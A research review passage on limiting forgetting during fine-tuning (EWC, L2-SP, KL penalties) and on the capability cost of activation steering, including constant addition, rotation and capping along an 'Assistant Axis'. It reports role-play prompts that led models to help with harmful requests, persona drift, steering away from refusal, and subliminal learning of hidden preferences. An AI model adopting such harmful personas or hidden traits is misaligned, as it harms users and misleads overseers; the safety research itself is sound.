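Here the pull toward the old weights also improved performance on the new task. $L^2$-SP beat weight decay by 2.0 points with 30 images per class and by 1.1 points with 60. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a pull improves an estimate when the data are noisy and the reference is close to the right value.

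The last column of the table uses elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* to let one network learn tasks in sequence. They compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. The stiffness $F_i$ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix for weight $i$. To estimate it, a program runs the old task's data through the network and averages the squared slope of the output's log-probability with respect to the weight. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the penalty if its $F_i$ is 4, and 0.00005 if its $F_i$ is 0.01.

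Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled into a different fixed order. A uniform pull preserved much of the network's performance on the first task but kept it from learning the second properly. With EWC, it learned both. The image classifiers of Li and colleagues gained little from EWC's weighting, perhaps because their new tasks resembled the old ones and required smaller changes.

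### Elastic weight consolidation and directional leakage

EWC and directional leakage both pull selectively, but they select on different grounds. Their contributions to an update are

$$-\lambda F\,(w - w^0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -r\,(I-P)\,(w - w^0).$$

EWC computes the diagonal matrix $F$ from the old task, so $F$ contains no information about the new data. Directional leakage instead computes $P$ from the new data and pulls the weights only in directions that those data leave undetermined, whether or not the old task depends on those directions.

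An example with two weights, $p$ and $q$, shows how much the two methods can differ. The old task has the loss $\tfrac12 p^2$ and the new task has $\tfrac12(p-1)^2$, so neither depends on $q$. The reference is $p = q = 0$, but noise has moved $q$ to 0.5. With $\lambda = \alpha = 1$, the weights settle as follows.

| Pull | $p$ | $q$ | New-task loss | Old-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
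| EWC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Directional leakage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $L^2$-SP | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

EWC pulls only on $p$, which prevents three quarters of the damage to the old task but gives up a quarter of the possible improvement on the new one. Directional leakage pulls only on $q$, which doesn't affect performance on either task. It would help later if a third task depended on $q$. $L^2$-SP pulls on both $p$ and $q$.

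If the old task depends on $q$ instead of $p$, both methods return $q$ to zero and leave $p$ free, so the network keeps the old skill without getting worse at the new one. The more closely real tasks resemble this case, the less EWC reduces performance on the new task.

EWC can also penalize harmless changes, because it treats each weight separately. Suppose the old task depends only on the sum $p + q$, and the new task's best setting is $p = 1$ and $q = -1$. Moving there would not affect the old task. But changing either weight alone would, so EWC pulls on both, and with equal curvatures and $\lambda = 1$ the network stops halfway. The new task loses a quarter of its possible improvement, with no benefit to the old task.

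### Measured trade-offs in language models

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation*, 2025) compared a uniform pull with one that, like EWC, weights each parameter by its importance. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and measured forgetting on three tests of common sense and science. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The additional weights initially have no effect on the output, so pulling them back to their starting values pulls the model toward its original state.

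They tested strengths of the weighted pull from 1 to 1,000,000, in factors of ten, and chose two settings for each method, one that favoured the new task and one that favoured the old ones.

| Pull | Setting | New task | Old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.8% | 60.9% |
| Weighted | Favours new task | 25.3% | 63.5% |
| Weighted | Favours old tasks | 24.0% | 64.9% |
| Uniform | Favours new task | 24.8% | 63.3% |
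| Uniform | Favours old tasks | 18.4% | 65.7% |

A mild pull, uniform or weighted, reduced the loss on the old tasks by about 2.5 points without measurably lowering the new-task score. The weighting made a difference only when the pull was strong. The strong uniform pull lowered the new-task score by 6.4 points, about a quarter, while the strong weighted pull lowered it by 0.8, which is within the variation between the three runs of each method. Sliwa and colleagues estimated importance on data from the same three benchmarks that they used to measure forgetting, which favours the weighted pull. However, importance estimates from a single benchmark also reduced forgetting on the other two. A more elaborate estimate that included interactions between weights did not improve results further, so the problem with $p + q$ may not have mattered much here.

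Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about a million sentence pairs at a time and tested eleven ways to reduce forgetting. They measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score, and general ability with a score that averages eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. The general score was 44.9 before training.

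| Training data | COMET before | COMET, no pull | COMET, EWC | General, no pull | General, EWC | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic to English | 45.6 | 71.5 | 70.9 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 100 |
| Arabic to English | 75.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 36.8 | 44.0 | 1,000 |
| Spanish to English | 81.3 | 86.2 | 85.9 | 37.9 | 44.2 | 1,000 |

EWC gave up 2% of the translation gain for Amharic and prevented 60% of the general loss. It gave up 12% and prevented 89% for Arabic, and gave up 6% and prevented 90% for Spanish. These figures are from the best setting for each language, selected by the sum of the two scores, so a developer who had to guess $\lambda$ might do worse. For almost every setting of another method, though, some setting of EWC was better on both scores.

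Scholz and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to translate between Spanish and English in both directions. This time they also tested whether the model still followed instructions about a translation, such as requests for a formal tone, feminine word forms or a shorter text.

| Method | COMET | General | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
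| No pull | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| Selective pull, $\lambda = 5$ | 86.8 | 60.2 | 53.3 |
| KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 86.9 | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| Added examples of the instructions | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |

EWC preserved nearly all of the general score without reducing translation quality, but the model still stopped following instructions about translations. Estimating importance from examples of those instructions did not help (34.8). Scholz and colleagues suggest that translation training barely affects the weights behind general skills but pushes constantly on those behind the instructions, because following them also involves translating. The general skills would then depend on weights like $q$ in the case where EWC and directional leakage agree, and the instructions on weights like $p$. They did not measure how far individual weights moved,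 so this remains a hypothesis.

The pull toward the old weights conflicts with the training data, which consisted of plain translation requests. A model can both translate well and follow instructions, as the one trained on added examples did. Those examples supply the missing information directly, but what the model learned from them was narrow, and the score fell to 33.7 when they worded the instructions differently from the test.

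The selective pull draws a group of weights toward their old values only when an update appears, based on the gradient, to be heading toward higher loss. It preserved more of the translation instructions than EWC did. As conditional corrections generally do, it lowered translation quality only slightly, with a COMET score 0.2 below that of training without a pull. However, its general average hides a large drop on a reading-comprehension test, from 61.5 to 27.1, compared with final scores of 36.4 for training without a pull and 62.1 for EWC.

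The best strength of the pull varies with the model and the data. *GAIN* (2026) trained GPT-2 Large on several kinds of text in turn, using EWC with LoRA. When the strength, $\lambda$, was 1,000, later training raised error on earlier texts by 3.3%. It lowered that error by 5.3% at 10,000 and by 11.7% at 100,000. But at the highest setting, error on the text being learned fell by only 14.7%, compared with more than 17.3% at the two lower settings.

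The importance estimate can also fail when a network is already confident and correct on the old data, because the slopes there are small and EWC may protect the network only weakly. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a model for images and text, trained on a series of tasks with standard EWC, lost 90.66% of what it had gained on one of them. A corrected estimate, called EWC-DR, cut this loss to 27.48% with little change in how well the model learned new tasks. In Scholz and colleagues' Amharic experiment, however, the best EWC-DR setting kept the general score no higher than training without a pull, and they dropped the method before moving to the larger model.

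### Does the change in outputs predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that forgetting follows the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task. If they are right, a pull on the weights is an indirect remedy, because forgetting depends on how far the outputs move, not how far the weights move. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty left older skills almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by degrading them.

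To compare possible predictors of forgetting, the researchers trained a small network to classify both digits and clothing. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as an answer for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The distance between old and new weights accounted for 34% when all weights counted equally, and for 58% when they were weighted by the Fisher information. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

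The correlation could have a common cause, so Shenfeld and colleagues also intervened. They computed the fully correct labelling closest to the network's original outputs and used it for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

Later results are more mixed. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on an arithmetic puzzle, supervised training raised accuracy on the puzzle by 25.5 points but lowered accuracy on other tasks by 36.4. Reinforcement learning raised puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on other tasks. But the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. Adding a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ also made little difference to the balance between learning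 and forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own current responses. Supervised training caused much less forgetting when they had the model generate new responses at the start of each pass through the data.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured the correlation for two language models. It was moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another, but each correlation was calculated from only six trained models.

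The translation experiments are a harder test, because Scholz and colleagues directly penalised the KL divergence on the translation prompts. This raised the general score by only 2 points, while EWC raised it by more than 9 and produced equally good translations. They do not report the divergence, so the penalty may have reduced it too little. The penalty also restrains only changes that affect the outputs on translation prompts, so other skills can still change. For small weight changes, EWC has the same form as a KL penalty, except that it takes the Fisher information from examples of the old skills and keeps only its diagonal.

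The KL divergence on the new task may therefore be a useful warning sign of forgetting when a developer compares training methods, even if it isn't the best quantity to penalise. Distance between weights predicted forgetting poorly across methods but worked well as a penalty with suitable weighting.

### Pulls that preserve the ability to learn

A network that learns many tasks one after another can also lose plasticity, meaning that it learns each new task less well than a fresh network would. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) counters this with a penalty that has the same form as $L^2$-SP but uses the weights' values before any training as the reference.

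This pull is meant to return weights that have become useless to their initial values, while weights that the current task uses heavily keep most of their learned change. With a pull of 0.01, a weight on which the loss has a curvature of 1 keeps 99% of its learned change, while one with a curvature of 0.0001 keeps only 1%. The pull preserved plasticity significantly better than ordinary weight decay did, likely in part because weights close to zero pass on only weak signals and learn slowly, whereas the initial values were chosen to make learning work. A constant pull similarly helped the adaptive controller whose plant changed while its input was zero. The pull helps with future tasks but harms performance on past ones, because skills that the current task does not use fade first.

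Pulling a model toward its original weights can also help it learn things the developer doesn't want. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs picks up a hidden preference, such as a fondness for cats, even though the outputs appear unrelated to it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students with large LoRA additions (rank 128 or 256) barely acquired the preference from 10,000 examples. When a tuned penalty on the size of the additions held these students near their original weights, they acquired it about as strongly as a student with a much smaller addition (rank 8), or more strongly. A plausible explanation is that a large addition can fit the examples one by one, while a restricted one has to rely on what they have in common, including the hidden preference.

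## How much capability does constant activation steering cost?

Constant activation steering adds the same vector to a model's activations at every token. Weak steering usually reduces capability only slightly, while strong steering can ruin the output. At intermediate strengths, the measured loss depends on the test. Steering that barely lowers multiple-choice scores can lower scores on a test of multi-step arithmetic by ten percentage points.

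### Making and adding a direction

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses a common recipe called contrastive activation addition. To find a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, a program takes 900 questions and pairs each with a sycophantic answer and an independent one. It runs both versions through the model and records the activations after one layer, at the token that carries the answer. Because the two versions share a question, the difference between their activations mostly reflects the answer. The steering direction is the average difference over all $N$ pairs:

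$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

When the model later writes a response, the program changes the activations $h$ at that layer to

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes sycophancy more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The value of $\alpha$ is hard to interpret by itself because activations are much longer in some models than in others. Raj therefore also reports the push's relative strength, which is its length divided by the typical length of $h$. For example, a push of length 2 on activations of length 10 has a relative strength of 0.2.

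### Why stronger pushes do more damage

The later layers learned to process the activations that training text produces. A strong push gives them combinations of activations that rarely or never occurred in training.

The push can also weaken the other information in an activation. Vu and Nguyen (*Angular Steering*, 2025) point out that current models rescale activations to a standard length before each block of calculations uses them. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the push is at right angles to it. A push of length 10 raises the total length to 14.1, so rescaling shrinks the original content to 71% of its former size. A push of length 20 shrinks it to 45%.

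Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn the first explanation into a formula. They assume that the activations for text the model handles well lie close to a familiar region, and that the later layers become less reliable as steering moves activations away from it. They call this reliability validity and model it, for positive $\alpha$, as

$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha-\alpha_+)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}.$$

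Here $\alpha_+$ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the familiar region, $L$ sets how far steering can push the activation before validity drops, and $p$ sets how fast validity drops. Negative strengths have a separate set of three constants.

To test the formula, Xu and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the trait and one without. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities shows how much more likely the model is to give the one with the trait. They used the sum of the probabilities as a measure of utility, the model's ability to give a sensible answer of either kind. Under the formula, the log-odds of utility should follow $D(\alpha)$ alone, while the log-odds of the trait should follow $D(\alpha)$ multiplied by a term that grows with $\alpha$.

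A worked example shows the consequence, with $\alpha_+ = 0$, $L = 100$, $p = 1$ and a trait term equal to $\alpha$.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Validity | Effect on the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4 |

Weak steering barely reduces validity, because the loss grows with the square of the steering strength. Once the strength reaches 10, increasing it further also weakens the trait that steering is meant to produce. A strength of 20 has the same effect on the trait as a strength of 5, with a quarter of the validity.

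The formula closely fitted the measured curves in two models with seven and nine billion parameters. It explained an average of 98–99% of the variation in utility and 94–99% of the variation in the trait, depending on the method. It fitted equally well when Xu and colleagues scaled a change in the weights up or down instead of adding a vector. However, the utility curve has up to eight adjustable constants, which make it easy to fit a smooth curve with one peak. They also did not measure how far the activations were from the familiar region, so the fit supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it.

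Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar pattern when they steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 traits, from personality dimensions to pirates and public figures. As steering strength increased, expression of the trait rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 under steering and about 88 when a prompt asked for the trait. Relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models they prompted.

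These averages probably overstate how much well-tuned steering reduces capability, because they cover all trials, at strengths from 1 to 20, and coherence was close to zero at the top of that range. Bas and Novak do not state how much each strength contributed to the averages.

### Steering within a capability budget

Raj's study examines how large an effect steering can achieve with a limited loss of capability. It covers seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate reward, in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each behaviour is steered in both directions, which gives 56 cases.

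Three multiple-choice tests define the limit: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (everyday events). Let $L_k(\alpha)$ be the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on test $k$. The capability margin is the worst of the three:

$$C(\alpha) = \min_k L_k(\alpha).$$

A steering strength $\alpha$ is acceptable under a budget $\varepsilon$ if $C(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$. Raj first picked the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, then the acceptable strength with the largest effect. If no strength was acceptable, Raj left the model unsteered. Raj then kept the settings fixed and checked them on new questions.

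| Budget | Cases with any steering | Passed both checks on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

Under the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 steered cases kept their effect on the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit on capability. Part of this failure comes from statistical uncertainty. If a push changes 4% of 1,500 answers, half for the better and half for the worse, it has no net effect, but the lower end of the interval is still about one point below zero. The increase from 9 to 40 cases therefore overstates how much real damage the looser budget permits.

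Steering had a moderate effect across the 109 settings Raj selected, raising the probability of the intended answer on new questions by an average of 12.4 percentage points.

Raj compared each setting with three kinds of control direction, using 20 of each. Norm-matched directions were random directions of the same length as the real steering direction. For label-shuffled directions, Raj swapped the two answers in about half of the pairs before averaging. The third kind were random directions scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did, measured by KL divergence.

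All three types of control had average effects close to zero. The real direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the norm-matched controls at 105 of the 109 settings, of the KL-matched controls at 92, and of the label-shuffled controls at 79. Shuffled directions are a harder test, probably because they can keep part of the real direction by chance. The KL-matched controls matter most because they make it unlikely that steering changes behaviour just by disrupting the model. Capability was not measured with any of the controls, so it is still unclear whether a learned direction does more damage than a random one of the same length.

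### Losses outside the protected tests

Raj also tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on tasks not used to choose them. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, so the model gave each actual next token about 6% less probability on average. Both losses tended to grow with the relative strength of the push. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is more reliable than any single result.

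In free writing, Llama 3.1 failed to stop within 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered it away from refusing and on 5 of 24 when Raj steered it toward hallucination (inventing facts). Across the four models, steering toward or away from hallucination raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a four-point scale. Steering away from hallucination had worked on multiple-choice questions, so the extra errors in free writing may be a side effect of steering.

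Multiple-choice tests can miss such losses because the model makes only one decision per question. A mathematics solution takes many steps, and the push acts on each of them. If it adds a 1% chance of error at each of ten steps, about 10% of previously correct solutions fail.

*Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) showed that MMLU can miss a large cost of steering. When only the last token position was steered, scores stayed flat at every strength, because the test involves a single prediction. Steering all positions reduced accuracy from 80% to 36%. Raj's steering starts where the answer begins, which may help explain why the multiple-choice scores held up better than the mathematics scores.

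This also weakens some of the evidence that steering reduces capability only slightly. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, typically changed by less than 5%, although its table includes one change of 12.3. Both tests require only short answers.

For three models, Bhandari and Wade found the steering strength that produced a set fraction, usually half, of the largest measured change in sentiment. They then compared scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, at that strength with those of the unsteered model. The average loss was 2 to 5 points, on 200 questions per run. They accepted a fraction only if the loss was below 10 points and otherwise tried a smaller one, which excluded very large losses from the results. Even so, the results show that steering can noticeably change tone with a smaller loss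 than Raj's average.

### Where the usable range ends

They mainly studied quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 changed the cost of sentiment steering by −1.0 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.6 to 0.7. That interval lies within the 3-point margin they had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. The 4-bit result was inconclusive, at −1.7 points with an interval from −6.7 to 3.3. Quantisation itself could do more harm than steering. Without any steering, the 4-bit version of Mistral 7B scored 36.5% on GSM8K, compared with 54.5% for the original.

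Steering the length of the model's reasoning had very different results. Pushes toward longer reasoning worked gradually at first; Qwen's median response, for example, grew from 203 to 258 tokens. Stronger pushes made the text run on to the length limit, and even stronger ones caused total failure. Pushes toward shorter reasoning saved at most 12–30%, depending on the model, before the output suddenly became empty. The table gives the range of strengths with few or no failures. The last column, calculated for this report, divides that range by the typical length of the activation vectors.

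| Model | Usable strengths | Typical activation length | Relative range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −40 to 40 | 267 | −15% to 15% |
| Mistral-7B | −4 to 4 | 10.4 | −38% to 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −200 to 200 | 403 | −50% to 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6 to 8 | 9.4 | −64% to 85% |

The widest range is 50 times the narrowest in raw numbers but only about five times when measured relative to activation length, so activation length explains most of the difference between models but not all of it. A developer who moves a steering setting to another model has to find the limit again, and a smooth response at lower strengths gives little warning of a sudden collapse.

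### Does a prompt do the same job for less?

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, using 500 concepts for most tests. Its side-effect score averages eleven measures, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics and bias. Any activation steering method that had a stronger effect than a written prompt also had larger side effects, and stronger steering generally increased them.

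The gap was wide for simple addition. The table shows the smaller model's results on scales from 0 to 2, with each method at its best overall strength. The researchers also repeated the test with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance (English / other languages) | Loss of fluency (English / other languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
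| Average-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent | 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.35 / 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |

In the other languages, the average-difference vector had almost the same effect on the concept (0.31), but its losses more than doubled. A strength that is safe in one setting may therefore be too high in another. Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20 in both models. Since Raj found that the best layer varies with the model and the behaviour, a better choice of layer might narrow the gap.

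Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tasks. Steering in the opposite direction eliminated these gains or turned them into losses, which suggests that the steering directions contained other useful features besides the intended one.

### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a steering vector can move an activation any distance. Vu and Nguyen limit the change by rotating activations within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane is the steering direction, and the other captures how that direction varies between layers. If an activation's components in the plane are 3 and 4, their combined length is 5, so rotating them fully onto the steering direction gives 5 and 0. The rotation doesn't change the activation's total length or the part of it outside the plane. It can move an activation by at most twice the length of the part in the plane.

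One study steered refusal in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using steering angles 10 degrees apart around a full circle. Accuracy on six short benchmarks mostly stayed close to the unsteered level, except in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose scores dropped at about a third of the angles. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so losses of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

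However, the benchmark runs rotated only activations that already pointed toward refusal, so these results are not evidence about constant steering. Vu and Nguyen evaluated constant rotation by the quality of the generated text. Models with 7 billion parameters or more stayed coherent at every angle, while the two 3-billion-parameter models often did not.

Steering can also preserve accuracy simply because it has little effect. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of rotation preserved the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B but changed its behaviour on fewer than 10% of prompts. Addition changed its behaviour on 30–40% of prompts but lowered accuracy by 10–20%.

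Their own method, COAST, fixes how closely the steered activation must align with the steering direction, then looks for the least disruptive way to get there. With $h$ and the direction $d$ scaled to length 1, it chooses the new activation $x$ by

$$\min_x\;(x-h)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,(x-h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x\| = 1,\;\; d^{\mathsf T}x = a.$$

The number $a$ sets the alignment. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^{\mathsf T}$ over ordinary text, so changes are penalized more in directions where activations on ordinary text are typically large. Elastic weight consolidation applies the same idea to weights.

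A three-dimensional example shows how the weighting can help. Let $h = (0, 1, 0)$, with the steering direction along the first axis and $a = 0.6$. Rotating $h$ directly toward that direction gives $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Suppose all three axes have weight 1 in $\Sigma$, but activity on the first and third tends to rise and fall together, with an off-diagonal entry of 0.5. The squared change in $h$, weighted by $\Sigma$, is then 0.40. COAST instead gives about $(0.6, 0.77, -0.23)$, which reduces the weighted squared change to 0.33 because the small negative move on the third axis partly offsets the effect of the move on the first.

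COAST was up to 20% more accurate than addition at the same steering effect and slowed the model by at most 4%. Most of this advantage seems to come from the rotation, because the straight rotation did nearly as well without $\Sigma$.

| Model | Accuracy, straight rotation | Accuracy, COAST | Prompts changed, straight rotation | Prompts changed, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 60.4% | 52.7% | 54.8% |
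| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0% | 65.7% | 51.7% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.9% | 72.2% | 19.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4% | 71.4% | 7.6% | 6.9% |

COAST scored higher on mathematics in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. In Qwen2.5-14B, the quantity that COAST minimises also had a strong negative correlation with accuracy ($r$ below −0.9 on every benchmark). This is weaker support than it looks, because stronger steering increases both that quantity and the loss of accuracy, so any measure of the size of the push would show some correlation.

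### Steering toward a model's own normal state

Raj, Xu and colleagues, Bas and Novak, Bhandari and Wade, and Yang and colleagues all steered models toward new traits or away from their usual behaviour. The tests of rotation and COAST did too, by changing how readily a model refuses. None of these studies used a constant push to return a model to its normal activity after something had moved it away. Such a push would move activations back into the familiar region instead of out of it, so it should reduce capability less, at least on the responses that need correcting.

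A constant push also acts on responses that were already normal. Suppose normal activity along a direction is 0, and 10% of responses have shifted to −1. A push of 1 corrects those but moves the other 90% to 1, which raises the average squared deviation from 0.1 to 0.9. The best constant push, 0.1, lowers the average only from 0.1 to 0.09. If every response had shifted to −1, a push of 1 would remove the whole deviation. Constant steering therefore suits a shift that affects everything the model writes, but an occasional shift needs a correction that acts only when it occurs.

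A similar mismatch appears in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which steered Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty and toward compassion. With one method, compassion steering largely preserved capability, but honesty steering lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. According to the paper, neutral text already lay below the boundary the method used to define honesty, so the method also pushed hard on text that needed no correction.

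## Do conditional and feedback-controlled steering cost less?

Steering that acts only on unusual activity can reduce harmful behaviour with little or no measured loss of capability, as long as ordinary text stays outside the range that triggers it. When one method set this range incorrectly, it lowered test scores more than constant steering did. Controllers that vary the strength of steering have also preserved task performance, though in some tests they barely changed the targeted behaviour.

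### Capping activity along the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a chat model's activations that separates its usual helpful-assistant manner from the manner of other characters. They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A second model judged which responses were fully in character, and the researchers averaged the activations for those. They also averaged the activations for responses given without a role. The Assistant Axis is the average without a role minus the average over all the roles.

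The roles varied most along a similar direction, with evaluators and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The default assistant was close to the evaluator and consultant end.

In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near their usual position on the axis when the user wanted help with code, but moved away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, which differs from parameter drift. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Persona drift therefore seems to depend more on each new message than on gradual buildup, although earlier turns also influence what the user writes next.

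Activation capping sets a minimum $\tau$ for activity along the axis. With the axis $v$ scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0),$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activity along the axis. If $\tau$ is 5, capping raises an activity of 3 to 5 and leaves an activity of 7 alone. It is a corrective pull with a dead zone above the threshold and a gain of 1 below it, so it removes the whole shortfall at once and does not overshoot.

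To choose the threshold, Lu and colleagues measured activity in 912,000 samples per model, both in and out of character, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th best balanced reducing harmful responses against preserving capability. It was also close to the average for the model's default responses, so the dead zone, where capping changes nothing, may be narrower than a 25th-percentile threshold suggests. If ordinary activity follows a bell curve and the threshold is at its average, capping acts on half of tokens and raises activity by an average of 0.4 standard deviations across all tokens. If the threshold is one standard deviation lower, capping acts on 16% of tokens and the average change is 0.08 standard deviations. A constant push of one standard deviation would shift activity by that full amount on every token.

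Capping a single layer had too little effect. After trying different positions and widths, the researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71). They did not report capping results for Gemma.

Lu and colleagues tested the capped models on 1,100 prompts that ask a model to play a character who would help with harmful requests. Without steering, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers report that capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, while a summary by Anthropic, where several of them work, gives a figure of roughly 50%. If the prompts succeeded 80% of the time without capping, they would still succeed about 32% to 40% of the time with it.

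The researchers measured capability on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions, 541 problems), MMLU Pro (general knowledge, 1,400), GSM8K (school mathematics, 1,000) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence, 171). They report no loss of performance at the chosen settings, and some settings slightly improved some scores. The GSM8K result is encouraging because constant steering lowered scores on that benchmark by an average of 10 points in Raj's study. But Raj steered smaller models in other directions, and the capping researchers compared capped models with unsteered ones, not with models given a constant push that prevents as much harm.

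The finding of no loss is also somewhat optimistic. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same tests, and they added up the changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. Small differences are hard to interpret too. In a related experiment, switching to faster software for running the models was alone enough to lower scores by 2–3%.

A model can also return to its usual position without help, as Qwen did in one conversation. The opening prompt gave Qwen a criminal role, and its activity along the axis dropped. As the user moved on to practical questions, the activity rose back into the normal range, and Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. A cap matters most before such a recovery, or when the conversation keeps pushing the model away from its usual position.

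### Where the dead zone lies

A dead zone protects ordinary text only if that text falls inside it. The two conditional methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* use a classifier to set the boundary of this zone. The classifier learned to separate a model's honest responses from its dishonest ones in 50 scenarios for honesty, and compassionate responses from dismissive ones for compassion.

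Let $\rho$ be a token's activity along the steering direction and $m$ the boundary. Neither method changes a token with $\rho \ge m$. Below the boundary, they change the activity to

$$\rho' = s \quad\text{(jump)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho' = \rho + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho) \quad\text{(mirror)}.$$

The jump method moves every such token to the same target $s$, however small its shortfall. The mirror method corrects each one in proportion to its shortfall, and with $\alpha = 1$ it reflects the token across the boundary.

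Both methods ran at high strengths. For honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, the jump target lay 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response. The mirror correction used $\alpha = 4$, which made it eight times the shortfall. It moves the token far past the boundary without causing oscillation, because it acts once per token, at one layer, and nothing pulls the token back from the other side. A repeated two-sided correction with a gain of eight would be unstable.

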